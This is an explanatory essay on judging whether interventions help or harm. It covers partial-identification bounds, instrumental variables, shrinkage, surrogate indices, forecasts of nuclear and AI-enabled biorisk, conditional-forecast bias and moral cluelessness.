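A bigger sample reduces errors due to chance, but not errors that arise because the people who received an intervention already differed from those who didn't. Researchers compared prisoners in New York who had chosen to take college courses with similar-looking prisoners who had not. In a comment reproduced in *Arnold Foundation and Vera Institute argue about a study of the effectiveness of college education programs in prison* (2024), the economist Jennifer Doleac objected that those who enrolled were very likely more motivated to change, or more able to focus on their goals. That alone could explain why fewer of them reoffended, however many prisoners were studied.

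The economist Charles Manski has spent decades studying what trials and observational data can establish. In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, Manski (2026) describes the basic approach, which is to assume nothing about unobserved outcomes and calculate the range of effects consistent with the data.

Take a prison where half the inmates attend a course. Of those who attend, 30% reoffend after release, and of the others 50% do. What would happen if everyone attended? The records cover half the inmates, and they contribute 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.15 to the overall rate. Nobody knows how the other half would have behaved after the course. If none of them had reoffended, the overall rate would be 0.15, and if all of them had, it would be 0.65. By the same reasoning, the rate if nobody attended lies between 0.25 and 0.75. The effect of the course is the difference between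 these two rates:

- at best, 0.15 − 0.75 = −0.60
- at worst, 0.65 − 0.25 = +0.40

The course might therefore cut reoffending by 60 percentage points or raise it by 40. The simple comparison of 30% with 50% suggests a cut of 20.

For an outcome that either happens or doesn't, this range always has a width of 1. If a share q of people receive the intervention, the unknown outcomes leave a range of width 1 − q for the rate if everyone received it and q for the rate if no one did. The range for the effect always includes zero, because the data can't rule out that everyone would have had the same outcome with or without the intervention. So without assumptions, observational data cannot establish the sign. They do halve the range, which without any data runs from −1 to +1.

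*Manski Bounds* (Tabarrok, 2008) describes a case that Manski analysed with Daniel Nagin. Utah courts sent 11% of 13,197 juvenile offenders to residential treatment in the early 1970s. Within two years, 77% of them had reoffended, against 59% of the rest. The treatment seems to have done harm, unless judges sent the most difficult cases there. Without assumptions, its effect on the probability of reoffending could lie anywhere between −0.56 and +0.44.

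### Assumptions that fix the sign, and their price

Narrowing the range requires assumptions about who received the intervention or how it works. These are the results for the prison course, where a negative effect means less reoffending:

| Assumption | Possible effect on reoffending |
|---|---|
| None | −0.60 to +0.40 |
| The course never causes anyone to reoffend | −0.60 to 0 |
| Each inmate got whichever option was better for that inmate | −0.35 to +0.25 |
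| Those who attended were at least as likely to reoffend as the others, with or without the course | −0.60 to −0.20 |
| Those who attended were no more likely to reoffend than the others, with or without the course | −0.20 to +0.40 |
| Chance decided who attended | −0.20 |

If the prison had reserved the course for its most dangerous inmates, the sign would be clear, because attendees would have done better despite starting at higher risk. If the inmates were volunteers, as in New York, the same figures would leave the sign uncertain, because volunteers might have done better even without the course. Knowing how inmates came to attend would help more here than any number of extra records.

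Some of the assumptions are harder to justify than others. Assuming that the course never causes anyone to reoffend already settles most of the question of whether it helps or harms. An arrow in a causal diagram must meet the same strict requirement before it can be given a minus sign, and the prison visits show how easily a well-meant programme can fail it. Assuming random assignment gives a single figure, but this assumption is credible only if someone actually assigned people by lot and kept track of them all. The more an analyst assumes, the less credible the conclusion, a pattern Manski calls the Law of Decreasing Credibility.

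An analyst can also relax an assumption gradually. Suppose that the inmates who stayed away would have reoffended at a rate of 0.30 + d after the course, and that those who attended would have reoffended at a rate of 0.50 − d without it. The effect is −0.20 + d, so the course reduces reoffending if d is less than 0.20. Readers can judge whether motivation could make a difference of 20 percentage points. *Identification of Treatment Effects under Conditional Partial Independence* (2017) develops a formal version of this idea, with a single parameter that runs from random assignment to Manski's assumption-free range.

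Another way to narrow the range is to find what economists call an *instrumental variable*, something that affects who gets an intervention but not how well it works. Manski imagines three clinicians who treat similar patients but make different choices about treatment. Each clinician's records give a different range for the probability of survival under one treatment: 0.4 to 0.7, 0.2 to 0.6, and 0.5 to 1. If the patients are similar, the true probability must lie in all three ranges, and therefore between 0.5 and 0.6.

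In Utah, Manski and Nagin used the judicial district in this way and combined it with two rival assumptions about judges. For juveniles with one earlier referral, if judges chose whatever would best prevent reoffending, the effect of residential treatment was between +0.07 and +0.19, which is harmful. If judges sent the worst offenders there regardless, the same data gave an effect between −0.59 and −0.08, which is beneficial. To learn the sign, researchers would have had to find out how Utah judges made their decisions, perhaps by asking them.

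Later studies found better instruments in court procedures. Mueller-Smith (2015), in *The Criminal and Labor Market Impacts of Incarceration*, used the random assignment of defendants to courtrooms in Harris County, Texas, and found that prison increased the frequency and severity of later offences. Rose and Shem-Tov (2021) compared people just above and just below cutoffs in North Carolina's sentencing guidelines. They found that a year in prison made people 44% less likely to return to prison within three years, and 21% less likely within eight.

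Both designs are respectable, but they give estimates of opposite sign. The studies cover different states and measure different outcomes, since not everyone who reoffends goes back to prison. Their assumptions can also fail. Mueller-Smith points out that courtrooms differ in more than how often they imprison people, so simply comparing them may attribute the effects of other penalties to prison.

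Such designs also measure the effect only on some people. A comparison of courtrooms, for example, measures prison's effect only on defendants whom one judge would imprison and another would not. Manski considers such local effects irrelevant to policy and compares economists who study them to the drunk who looks for a lost key under the lamppost because the light is better there. *Instrumental Variables* (2014) defends them because ranges alone discard information. Two datasets can give the same range for the effect on the whole population even though one of them shows a clear benefit to an identifiable part of it. The article recommends reporting both the range and the local effect. That seems right, and which matters more depends on the decision. A court reconsidering borderline sentences needs the local effect, but a legislature considering abolishing prison would learn little from it.

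### Adding what people knew beforehand

Similar interventions have usually been tried before, and their record provides a starting point for interpreting a new study. Djulbegovic, Kumar and colleagues (2012), in *New treatments compared to established treatments in randomized trials*, collected 743 publicly funded trials with 297,744 patients. To avoid missing unpublished failures, they used only complete series of trials registered at or before the start. Slightly more than half of the new treatments turned out better than the established ones, a success rate that had not changed in half a century. On average, the new treatments reduced the odds or rate of the main bad outcome by 9%, and few were much better than the established ones.

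Researchers had thought these treatments promising enough to test on thousands of people, so good intentions and a plausible mechanism don't guarantee the sign. But most of the trials compared a new treatment with an established one, and a drug can do worse than an established one and still be much better than nothing, so the result doesn't mean that nearly half of new treatments are harmful. The even split is also partly due to ethics, since doctors may assign patients at random only when they are unsure which treatment is better. The review describes an earlier analysis in which new treatments did better in 56% of trials paid for by governments and charities but in 74% of those paid for by companies. The 743 trials are mostly in cancer and make up less than 1% of all randomized trials, and they are weak evidence about the success rate of, for example, new laws.

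A record like this can be combined with a new study by a standard formula. Let m be the best estimate of the effect before the study and t the standard deviation that expresses how uncertain it is. Let x be the study's estimate and s its standard error. If both uncertainties follow a normal curve, the new best estimate is

(m/t² + x/s²) / (1/t² + 1/s²)

This is a weighted average in which the more precise figure counts for more. Statisticians call the result *shrinkage*, because it pulls the study's estimate towards the prior one.

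Suppose that similar programmes have tended to backfire, so that the best estimate beforehand is a benefit of −1, with a standard deviation of 1. A study then finds a benefit of +2. If its standard error is 2, the combined estimate is

(−1/1 + 2/4) / (1/1 + 1/4) = −0.5 / 1.25 = −0.4

The programme still looks harmful, with about a 33% probability of helping. If the standard error is 1, which usually takes four times as many participants, the combined estimate is (−1 + 2) / 2 = +0.5, and the probability that the programme helps rises to 76%. The combined estimate becomes positive when the standard error drops below about 1.4.

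Shrinking an estimate toward a prior of zero can make it smaller but can't reverse its sign, though it can show how little a study has established. One study reported that attractive parents were 8 percentage points more likely to have daughters. If differences in the sex ratio are typically about 0.3 points in either direction, that estimate shrinks to less than 0.1 points, and the probability that attractive parents are more likely to have daughters at all is about 59%.

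The weakness of the method is that people may disagree about the prior. In the example above, someone who started from 0 would end up at +0.4 after the less precise study, while someone who started from −1 would end up at −0.4. After the more precise study, they would be at +1 and +0.5, so they would agree about the sign. The formula also accounts only for the error measured by the standard error, which covers chance but not bias. A huge study of volunteers has a tiny standard error, so its estimate can overwhelm a sensible prior even if it is biased.

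Someone who decides by expected value should act on the combined estimate, whether or not the study was statistically significant. Manski criticises the usual medical practice of keeping the old treatment unless a significance test favours the new one. The tests conventionally allow a 5% chance of switching when there is no difference, and a 10–20% chance of missing a real improvement. Nothing in the theory justifies those percentages, and they stay the same whether a mistake would give patients a headache or kill them.

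### A good average can hide harm

Even a perfectly reliable estimate of an intervention's average effect doesn't show how many people it makes worse off. In *What's the Harm?* (2022), Kallus shows that in general no amount of data can determine this number exactly, because nobody can observe the same person both with and without the intervention. Suppose one fair coin flip decides whether a person would find a job without a training scheme, and another decides whether the same person would find one with it. The scheme has no effect on average, but it harms the quarter of people who would have found a job only without it.

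The data do set limits. If a share a of people succeed without the intervention and a share b succeed with it, the fraction harmed lies between

max(0, a − b) and min(a, 1 − b)

If a scheme raises the share of people who find work from 50% to 60%, it may have harmed nobody and helped 10%, or harmed as many as 40% and helped 50%. Splitting people into groups can narrow this range. Suppose the share rises from 20% to 70% among the young but falls from 80% to 50% among an equal number of older people. The overall shares are still 50% and 60%, but the scheme must have harmed between 15% and 35% of everyone.

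Kallus applied this to a French experiment that offered unemployed people standard benefits, public job counselling or private job counselling. Switching from private to public counselling slightly raised the share who found work within six months. The overall figures alone were compatible with no harm to anyone. But when Kallus accounted for participants' characteristics, the lower limit on the share harmed rose above zero. The switch must therefore have kept some people from finding work in that time, though it was impossible to say exactly which people.

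By the same formula, and ignoring chance error, the drugs in the heart trial killed between 4.8% and 8.3% of the patients who took them. At the upper limit, they also saved 3.5%, whom the extra beats would otherwise have killed. If doctors could have recognised those patients in advance, it might have been right to restrict the drugs to them.

Someone who cares only about the average can ignore the fraction harmed, unless knowing it would help target the intervention better. Others will think that a scheme that leaves 40% of people without a job they would otherwise have had needs more justification than one that harms nobody, even if both raise employment equally. This disagreement is about values, as is the question of how much damage elsewhere is equal to a point of risk.

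Researchers can narrow these limits by using data on people's characteristics, but this normally requires a statistical model of how those characteristics affect the outcome, and the model may be wrong. *Model-Agnostic Covariate-Assisted Inference on Partially Identified Causal Effects* (2023) presents a method whose limits are valid even if the model is wrong, though a good model makes them tighter.

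Other researchers have asked the same question about surrogates. *On the Individual Surrogate Paradox* (2017) shows that a treatment can harm some people even when it worsens no one's surrogate and a better surrogate harms no one. *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers* (2026) therefore checks whether a surrogate tracks the treatment's effect on individuals across a range of populations, not only the one that supplied the data. The researcher still has to choose how wide to make that range, and a population outside it could behave differently.

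## Estimating the sign when the catastrophe has never happened

If a catastrophe has never happened, a trial can't show whether an intervention helps, harms or does nothing, because there are no cases to compare with and without it. A longer record adds little. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, but the chance of eighty years without a nuclear war would be 45% if the annual risk were 1%, and 92% if it were 0.1%. Since the record is barely enough to distinguish two risks that differ tenfold, we can't use it to tell whether a treaty cut or raised the risk by a fifth.

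When a catastrophe has never happened, analysts have to infer an intervention's effect from evidence about something else. *Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk* (Scouras, 2019) reviewed such attempts for nuclear war and concluded that it is often unknown whether a proposed measure would raise or lower the risk, even for cuts in nuclear arsenals. Smaller arsenals would make the worst possible war less destructive, but they might make war more likely, because fear of destruction helps deter it.

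### Near misses

Some events have to happen, or usually happen, before a catastrophe does. A nuclear war would probably begin with a crisis between nuclear powers, and crises have occurred often enough to study. The annual risk is then

crises per year × chance that a crisis leads to war

History gives a rough idea of how often crises occur, but the chance that one will escalate is much harder to estimate, even for people who took part. Scouras reports that President Kennedy put the chance that the Soviet Union would go to war during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 at between one in three and even. McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, later put it at no more than 1 in 100. If such a crisis occurs once in fifty years, Kennedy's figures imply an annual risk of 0.7% to 1%, and Bundy's at most 0.02%. Neither man knew at the time that a Soviet submarine had come close to launching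 a nuclear torpedo. Scouras thinks one could use that incident to defend either estimate, presumably because the launch came close but something prevented it.

An analyst who judges an intervention by the number of near misses assumes that the chance of each one escalating stays the same. Suppose a policy halves the number of crises but leaves leaders less time to think, so that the chance of war in each crisis rises from 1% to 3%. The overall risk of war then rises by half, even though there are half as many near misses. Counts also depend on who reports near misses, so a better reporting system can make a safer organisation look more dangerous.

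A near miss may itself change the risk. In *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) asked nuclear experts and skilled forecasters how an accidental nuclear explosion before 2030 would change their forecasts of a later catastrophe. The median participant would not have changed their forecast. About 15% would have lowered it, some because they expected the accident to frighten governments into taking precautions.

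### Models of the causal chain

A model can break the path to a catastrophe into more steps, each estimated separately. GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* uses six parameters, ranging from the number of people with the intent and resources to attempt an attack, through their chances of technical and operational success, to the chance of an epidemic and the number of deaths. The estimates come from past attacks, comparable events in other fields, a forecasting survey and interviews with experts.

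Multiplying uncertain numbers gives a very uncertain result. Scouras cites two estimates of the probability of nuclear terrorism. Matthew Bunn's is 29% within a decade, and John Mueller's is less than 1 in a million per attempt. Both could be right only if there were more than 300,000 attempts in ten years.

The sign of an intervention's effect can be easier to estimate than the total risk. If the intervention changes only one factor in the chain, the sign depends only on that factor. If it changes two in opposite directions, only the proportional changes matter. Suppose a safeguard cuts attackers' chance of technical success by 40% but draws attention to the method, so that 50% more people try. The risk is then 0.6 × 1.5 = 0.9 times what it was, whatever its original size. If 70% more people try, the factor is 1.02, so the safeguard slightly increases the risk.

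This shortcut works only for a single chain. Suppose the catastrophe can happen by two routes, and a measure halves the risk from the first but raises the risk from the second by 10%. If the routes are equally dangerous, the total risk falls by 20%. If the second is ten times as dangerous as the first, the total rises by about 5%. A model that omits the second route would then give the wrong sign, and estimating its other numbers more carefully would not correct it.

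Researchers can test some links by experiment. Active Site, a nonprofit, ran a randomized trial of whether large language models (LLMs), the AI systems behind chatbots, help novices with laboratory work relevant to making a virus. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that 153 people spent eight weeks on the tasks. Of those with only the internet, 6.6% completed all three core tasks, compared with 5.2% of those who also had LLMs. The difference was not statistically significant. If the groups were about equal in size, the data are compatible with LLMs changing the completion rate by anything from a loss of about 9 percentage points to a gain of about 6. The models dated from summer 2025, and later ones are far more capable, so the result is a poor guide to how strong this link is now.

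### Combining short-term measures

The economists Susan Athey, Raj Chetty, Guido Imbens and Hyunseung Kang developed a method for outcomes that do occur but take years to appear. Their *surrogate index* combines several short-term measures into one prediction of the long-term outcome. The analyst uses historical records to learn how the short-term measures predict the outcome, then uses that relationship to predict the outcome for each group in a new experiment and compares the predictions.

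Suppose past records show that having a job after one year adds 30 points to a person's chance of being employed ten years later, and that holding a qualification adds 20. A new training scheme lowers employment after one year by 10 points, because people are studying, but raises the share with a qualification by 20 points. The predicted effect on employment after ten years is

−0.10 × 30 + 0.20 × 20 = +1 point

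An evaluator who looked only at first-year employment would have concluded that the scheme backfired.

*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) sets out three assumptions behind the method:

- Nothing hidden influences both who receives the intervention and how they fare, which random assignment ensures.
- Once the short-term measures and people's earlier characteristics are known, knowing who received the intervention would not improve the prediction.
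- The short-term measures predict the outcome in the same way in the historical records and in the experiment.

Adding more short-term measures makes it more plausible that they capture everything the intervention does, but it does not remove the bias from hidden causes that affect both those measures and the long-term outcome. If motivated people are more likely both to gain qualifications and to stay in work, the records will overstate how much qualifications help people stay in work. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) warns that such confounding leads to overestimates of long-term effects, and the surrogate paradox can still reverse the sign.

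The method has done fairly well where companies could check it. In *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020), estimates from the index after the first month were indistinguishable from those based on actual revenue over 18 months. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (2023) compared the index with results after two months in experiments at Netflix. The two agreed about statistical significance roughly 95% of the time, but always predicting "not significant" would have matched the two-month results 79% of the time. Of the changes Netflix would have adopted based on the index, 79% had a significant benefit after two months. These made up 65% of all the changes with such a benefit.

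Two months is a short time, and Netflix has many past experiments to learn from. We have no records from which to learn which short-term measures predict a catastrophe that has never occurred. A surrogate index could estimate whether a safety routine will reduce serious laboratory accidents over ten years, but we would still need a separate argument that fewer accidents mean a lower risk of a pandemic.

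### Historical analogy

Officials in 1976 could not observe the pandemic they feared, so they compared the Fort Dix virus with the 1918 virus. Such an analogy assumes that the two cases are alike in whatever determines the outcome, and people often disagree about what that is.

The same history can support opposite conclusions about whether the spread of nuclear weapons raises or lowers the risk of nuclear war. As Scouras recounts, the political scientist Kenneth Waltz argued that more nuclear states would make nuclear war less likely, since states with these weapons have been very reluctant to fight each other directly. But in the same decades, established powers considered preventive attacks on states that were about to acquire the weapons, and a new nuclear state has little experience of managing a crisis. Both dangers arise in the years around acquisition, whereas Waltz's analogy is to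 states that have had the weapons for some time.

Long statistical records have similar problems. The US government's 2018 Nuclear Posture Review included a graph in which wars since 1945 had killed a smaller share of the world's population than in any earlier period since 1600, which seemed to show that nuclear weapons had saved lives. Scouras describes how analysts tried to reproduce the graph, could not, and found that it grouped the years into periods of unequal length. When they plotted deaths year by year, the period after 1945 resembled many earlier ones, and quiet periods had usually followed major wars. Even a correct graph could not have shown that nuclear weapons caused the drop in deaths.

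### Asking forecasters about specific measures

All these methods rely partly on judgement. Structured forecasting makes that judgement explicit by asking many people for numbers and reasons. Williams and colleagues asked 110 nuclear experts and 41 "superforecasters" (people who have done exceptionally well in forecasting tournaments) for the probability that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people within a five-year period by 2045. The median expert answered 5%, with the middle half of answers between 1% and 18.5%. The median superforecaster answered 1%, with the middle half between 0.15% and 2.3%.

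A second survey asked how particular policies would change that probability. These are the estimated reductions, with the middle half of answers in brackets:

| Policy | Experts | Superforecasters | Experts who expected an increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure crisis communications network | 25% (10–51%) | 15% (5–29%) | 0% |
| Reviews of safeguards against accidental use | 20% (6–39%) | 10% (2–25%) | 0% |
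| Limits on AI in nuclear command systems | 20% (4–40%) | 7% (2–17%) | 0% |
| Ratifying the nuclear test ban | 10% (0–33%) | 5% (0–20%) | 0% |
| Ending production of material for weapons | 9% (0–22%) | 3% (0–11%) | 0% |
| Ending the US president's sole authority to launch | 10% (0–25%) | 3% (0–17%) | 8% |
| All six together | 50% (31–80%) | 42% (24–75%) | 3% |

The experts agreed much more about the sign of each effect than about its size. None thought the communications network would raise the risk, but the middle half of their estimates of the reduction ranged from 0.02 to 4.4 points. Someone weighing the network against a harm elsewhere would need to know the size of that reduction. The clearest dispute about sign was over sharing the president's authority to launch, which some experts and 11% of superforecasters expected to increase the risk. They argued that it would slow the American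 response in a crisis and make American threats less credible.

The agreement partly reflects the choice of policies. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that their list leaned towards reducing nuclear capacities, although some experts believe that stronger arsenals would make catastrophe less likely. Few participants came from Russia, China or Korea, where people might have a different view of how their governments would react.

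The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran that survey with a partner, asked similar questions in 2025 about AI and biology. For *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts and 22 skilled forecasters estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert put it at 0.3%, or 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to synthesize influenza. With that same AI capability, the estimate fell to 0.4% if AI companies protected their models against *jailbreaking* (prompts that get round safeguards) and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA and RNA to screen customers and orders. By these estimates, the measures together would remove about nine tenths of the added risk, but the figures do not show how much each one contributes.

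The same experts put the risk at 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting experiments. Most participants expected this to happen after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had already done it by April 2025. If the conditional forecasts reliably predicted what people would believe, later forecasts should have been near 1.5%. Yet when Parry and colleagues surveyed 77 other experts and superforecasters for the Active Site trial, the median for a similar outbreak was still 0.3%. The middle half of answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a two-hundredfold range. The groups and questions differed somewhat, but people may also be poor at predicting how they will change their minds.

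### How accurate such forecasts are

The Active Site trial offered a rare chance to check forecasts of an effect. Before seeing the results, the median respondent expected 12% of novices to succeed with the internet alone and 27% with LLMs as well. That predicted gain of 15 points is well outside the range consistent with the trial's data. Superforecasters came closest, with 8% and 16%, while the 17 virologists predicted 30% and 40%. Three months later, 65 of the respondents answered again after seeing the results and each other's forecasts. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of outbreak risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, and the range of answers narrowed considerably, though some of that narrowing may be conformity to the other forecasts.

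There is little evidence about how well people forecast over long horizons. Williams and colleagues note that most demonstrations of forecasting skill cover one to six months. The longest record is in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (2023), for which Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored predictions made in 1988 and 1997 about events up to 25 years ahead. The score was the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), so 0 is perfect and always answering 50% gives 0.25.

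Specialists in nuclear proliferation had an average error score of 0.034 when forecasting which countries would openly acquire nuclear weapons, against 0.057 for non-specialists. On changes to national borders, specialists scored 0.097 and non-specialists 0.092, a difference that chance could easily explain. Errors grew with time on both subjects, but 2.5 times faster on borders. So some knowledge lasts for decades, at least about where a slow-moving danger is concentrated. But there were only 13 forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997, and only three countries changed their nuclear status. The answer scale also moved in steps of 10 points, so people who thought an event had a 3% chance had to answer zero. These results are therefore weak evidence about whether anyone can tell a 1% risk from a 5% one.

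More recent results are mixed. The Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in 2022 with 169 participants, and 38 of its questions had answers by mid-2025. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and subject experts were about equally accurate overall. Both groups underestimated progress in AI, and *What did forecasters get right and wrong* adds that this was especially true of superforecasters.

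Even a perfect record of predicting events would not prove skill at predicting the effects of policies. In 2045 people will know whether a nuclear catastrophe occurred, but not whether one would have occurred without a crisis communications network.

### Why a conditional forecast can have the wrong sign

Suppose that international tension is high or low with equal chance. Governments sign a treaty in 80% of high-tension cases, because they are frightened, and in only 20% of low-tension ones. The treaty lowers the risk of war in both:

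| | High tension | Low tension | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of war with the treaty | 10% | 1% | 8.2% |
| Risk of war without it | 15% | 2% | 4.6% |

The risks in the last column depend on which cases have a treaty. Of the cases with a treaty, 80% are tense, so war follows in 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 1 = 8.2% of them. Of the cases without one, only 20% are tense, so war follows in 0.2 × 15 + 0.8 × 2 = 4.6%. A forecaster who knew this and answered honestly would therefore give a higher risk of war if governments sign than if they do not. But if governments signed in every case, the risk would be (10 + 1) / 2 = 5.5%, and if they never signed, it would be (15 + 2) / 2 = 8.5%. The treaty actually reduces the risk by 3 points, even though the conditional forecast is 3.6 points higher with a treaty than without one.

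The error can also make a policy look more effective than it is. If governments signed the treaty in 20% of tense cases and 80% of calm ones, war would follow 2.8% of signed cases and 12.4% of unsigned ones. The treaty would then appear to cut the risk by 9.6 percentage points, more than three times its real effect.

In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a 2026 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert gave a 10% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing over a tenth of humanity by 2100 if AI progressed rapidly up to 2030, and 2% if it progressed slowly. A policy of slowing AI down would not necessarily remove 8 points of risk. Fierce competition between countries, for instance, could cause both rapid progress and carelessness, and a policy that slowed progress might leave the competition unchanged.

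Conditional prediction markets do not solve the problem. People trade on what will happen if a decision goes a certain way, and the organisers cancel the trades if it goes the other way. As dynomight points out in *Prediction market does not imply causation*, such markets yield conditional probabilities, which need not reflect cause and effect. Traders who want to make money should bet on the conditional probabilities, here 8.2% and 4.6%.

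One remedy is to ask for the effect directly. In their policy survey, Williams and colleagues told participants to count only what a policy would cause and to ignore what its adoption would reveal about relations between countries. Their earlier questions about events such as wars and summits didn't include this instruction, so those answers are not estimates of effects. The instruction is sensible, but nobody can check whether participants managed to separate the two. Asking about high and low tension separately would make the separation visible. The answers would be reductions of 5 points and 1 point, which average to the correct 3. Separate questions work only for common causes that the question writer has thought of.

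The economist Robin Hanson, who has long advocated using markets to guide decisions, calls the problem *Decision Selection Bias* and offers two remedies in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*. One is to announce the timing of a decision just before making it, so that traders needn't worry that it will depend on information they don't yet have. Once everyone knows that tension is high, the conditional forecasts become 10% and 15%, which reflect the treaty's actual benefit. This fails if the decision-makers have secret intelligence, as governments considering a treaty usually do.

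The other remedy is to make some decisions at random and ask for forecasts about only those. If a lottery settled one treaty decision in ten, tension would be high in half of those cases whether the result was to sign or not, so accurate forecasts would be 5.5% for signing and 8.5% for not signing. The organisers must obey the lottery, or traders will go back to guessing the reasons for each decision. No government would sign a nuclear treaty by lot, but a funder with more good applications than money could choose some laboratories at random for a new safety programme. The forecasts would then have to be about events common enough to score them against, such as serious accidents.

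## Cluelessness about total consequences

Forecasters who estimate the risk of nuclear war by 2045 can ignore everything after that year, but anyone who calls a treaty's total consequences good has to consider its effects for as long as there are people to affect. Besides the risk of war, the treaty affects what governments spend, how people live and who is born, and each of these changes leads to others.

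The philosopher James Lenman argued in *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000) that we know almost nothing about whether an act's total consequences are good or bad. Shiller, in *Chance and the dissipation of our acts' effects*, quotes Lenman's main example. In about 100 BC a bandit called Richard raids a village in southern Germany and kills everyone except Angie, a pregnant woman, whom he spares on a whim. Angie is an ancestor of Adolf Hitler. Anyone born in 1889 had so many lines of descent from that period that, as Shiller points out, most people of the time with any descendants in the twentieth century were also ancestors of Hitler.

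Small acts can have the same kind of effect. Greaves imagines helping an old woman across the road. Doing so changes the time other people get home by a few seconds, and some of them will conceive a child that day. A difference of a few seconds almost always means that a different sperm fertilizes the egg, so a different child is born. Everything that child and the child's descendants do is then a consequence of helping the woman, and much of it will matter more than her safe crossing.

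MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman, "Consequentialism and Cluelessness"* divide the argument into nine steps, which come down to these:

- Acts that affect who is born have enormous effects that nobody can trace, and a great many ordinary acts lead to acts of this kind.
- The consequences anyone can foresee are therefore a tiny part of the total.
- If the right act is the one with the best consequences, as consequentialists believe, we can hardly ever tell whether an act is right.
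- Starting the Holocaust also changed who was born, so a consequentialist could hardly tell whether even that was wrong.
- It plainly was wrong, so consequentialism is false.

Greaves thinks the difficulty is wider than this, because any plausible moral theory gives consequences some weight.

### Why remote effects neither fade nor cancel out

G. E. Moore suggested in 1903 that an act's effects may shrink with time, like ripples on a pond, and J. J. C. Smart later defended this view. Greaves answers that changing which child is born is not a small effect, and that the number of people whose existence depends on the original act grows with each generation.

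Shiller revives the idea with an argument about chance. If you shuffle a deck well and draw a card, your chance of drawing the three of diamonds doesn't depend on where it started. If the laws of physics involve enough genuine chance, which is unsettled, the generations between Richard and Hitler may have shuffled history in the same way. Sparing Angie made it possible for Hitler to be born, but it need not have changed the probability that somebody like Hitler would appear. Shuffling would remove only some kinds of effect, though. It doesn't put back a card that someone has taken out of the deck, so a lasting change such as a larger population could survive it.

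The other hope is that good and bad remote effects cancel out. Greaves uses the mathematics of *random walks* to show that they don't. Suppose an act has n remote effects, and each is equally likely to add or subtract one unit of value, independently of the others. Their sum is zero on average, but its typical size grows with the square root of n (the average distance from zero is about 0.8√n). If the act's foreseeable benefit is 10 units, the results are as follows:

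| Number of remote effects | Average size of their sum | Chance that the act is better overall |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8 | 82% |
| 10,000 | 80 | 54% |
| 1,000,000 | 800 | 50.4% |

Out of a million unforeseeable effects, all but about 800 cancel out. The remainder is about eighty times as large as the foreseeable benefit, and it is as likely to be bad as good. Greaves concludes that nobody should be much more than 50% confident that one act's actual consequences are better than another's.

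### Simple cluelessness and the principle of indifference

People can still choose by expected value. The remote effects have an expected value of zero in every row of the table, so the act's expected gain is still 10 units. For every story in which helping the old woman leads to a murderous dictator in the 22nd century, there is an equally plausible story in which walking past her leads to one. Greaves calls such cases *simple cluelessness* and thinks they pose no problem for decisions.

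This reply assumes that the two stories deserve equal probabilities. It relies on the *principle of indifference*, which says that two possibilities should have the same probability if the evidence gives no more reason to believe one than the other. Lenman rejects the principle, as many philosophers do, because it gives contradictory answers when people divide the possibilities differently. Suppose we know only that a book's cover has a single colour. The principle gives red a probability of 1/2 if we divide the possibilities into "red" and "not red", but 1/5 if we divide them into red, green, blue, yellow and anything else.

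Neither way of dividing up the colours seems especially natural, so perhaps the principle doesn't apply there. With quantities, several ways of dividing up the possibilities may seem natural. If the side of a cube is between 0 and 2 metres long, indifference about length gives a probability of 1/2 that it is shorter than 1 metre. But the cube's volume is between 0 and 8 cubic metres, and indifference about volume gives the same event a probability of only 1/8.

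Greaves accepts that the unrestricted principle is false but thinks some narrower version must be true. Someone who knows only that a coin has two sides should surely give heads a probability of 1/2. Medical researchers commonly start by assuming that no possibility is favoured, so a person who rejected all such reasoning would have no grounds for taking a doctor's advice. Nobody has worked out exactly what the narrower principle is. Still, the two stories about the old woman are mirror images, so equal probabilities are as reasonable for them as for the coin. *Consequentialism and the Principle of Indifference* (2004) similarly concludes that we cannot defend the principle independently, but that without it we would have to give up practical reasoning altogether.

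Lenman also objects that choosing by expected value needs a justification. If the justification is that it leads to better actual results, we are clueless about those too. The MIT OpenCourseWare notes suggest that a consequentialist could answer by making expected value the standard of right action, not just a method for finding the act with the best results. That seems a fair answer, since we don't usually blame people for consequences they couldn't have foreseen.

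### Complex cluelessness

Greaves takes a different kind of ignorance more seriously. *Complex cluelessness* about two acts arises under three conditions:

- We have some reasons to think that the unforeseeable consequences of the first act would tend to be substantially better than those of the second.
- We have some reasons to think that they would tend to be substantially worse.
- It is unclear how to weigh these reasons against each other.

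Malaria nets meet all three. In a lecture, Greaves started from an estimate that $3,000 spent on nets saves one young child, who gains about 60 years of healthy life. The further effects will almost certainly add up to more than 60 such years, but they may be gains or losses.

To judge the total consequences of saving children's lives, one would first have to know whether it makes the population larger. It may not, since parents who expect their children to survive tend to have fewer of them. Mogensen (2019), in *Maximal cluelessness*, reports that many studies found that lower fertility offset the lives saved, while others found that births fell by less than one for each death averted. The studies used such different methods that it is hard to draw a firm conclusion.

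One would then have to know whether a larger population is good. More people put more strain on the natural world, but they also produce more inventions. Some philosophers believe additional lives are good in themselves if they are worth living, and others care about how well people live on average. There may also be political effects. Greaves cites Emily Clough's worry that when foreigners pay for health services, governments may provide less and citizens may demand less of their governments.

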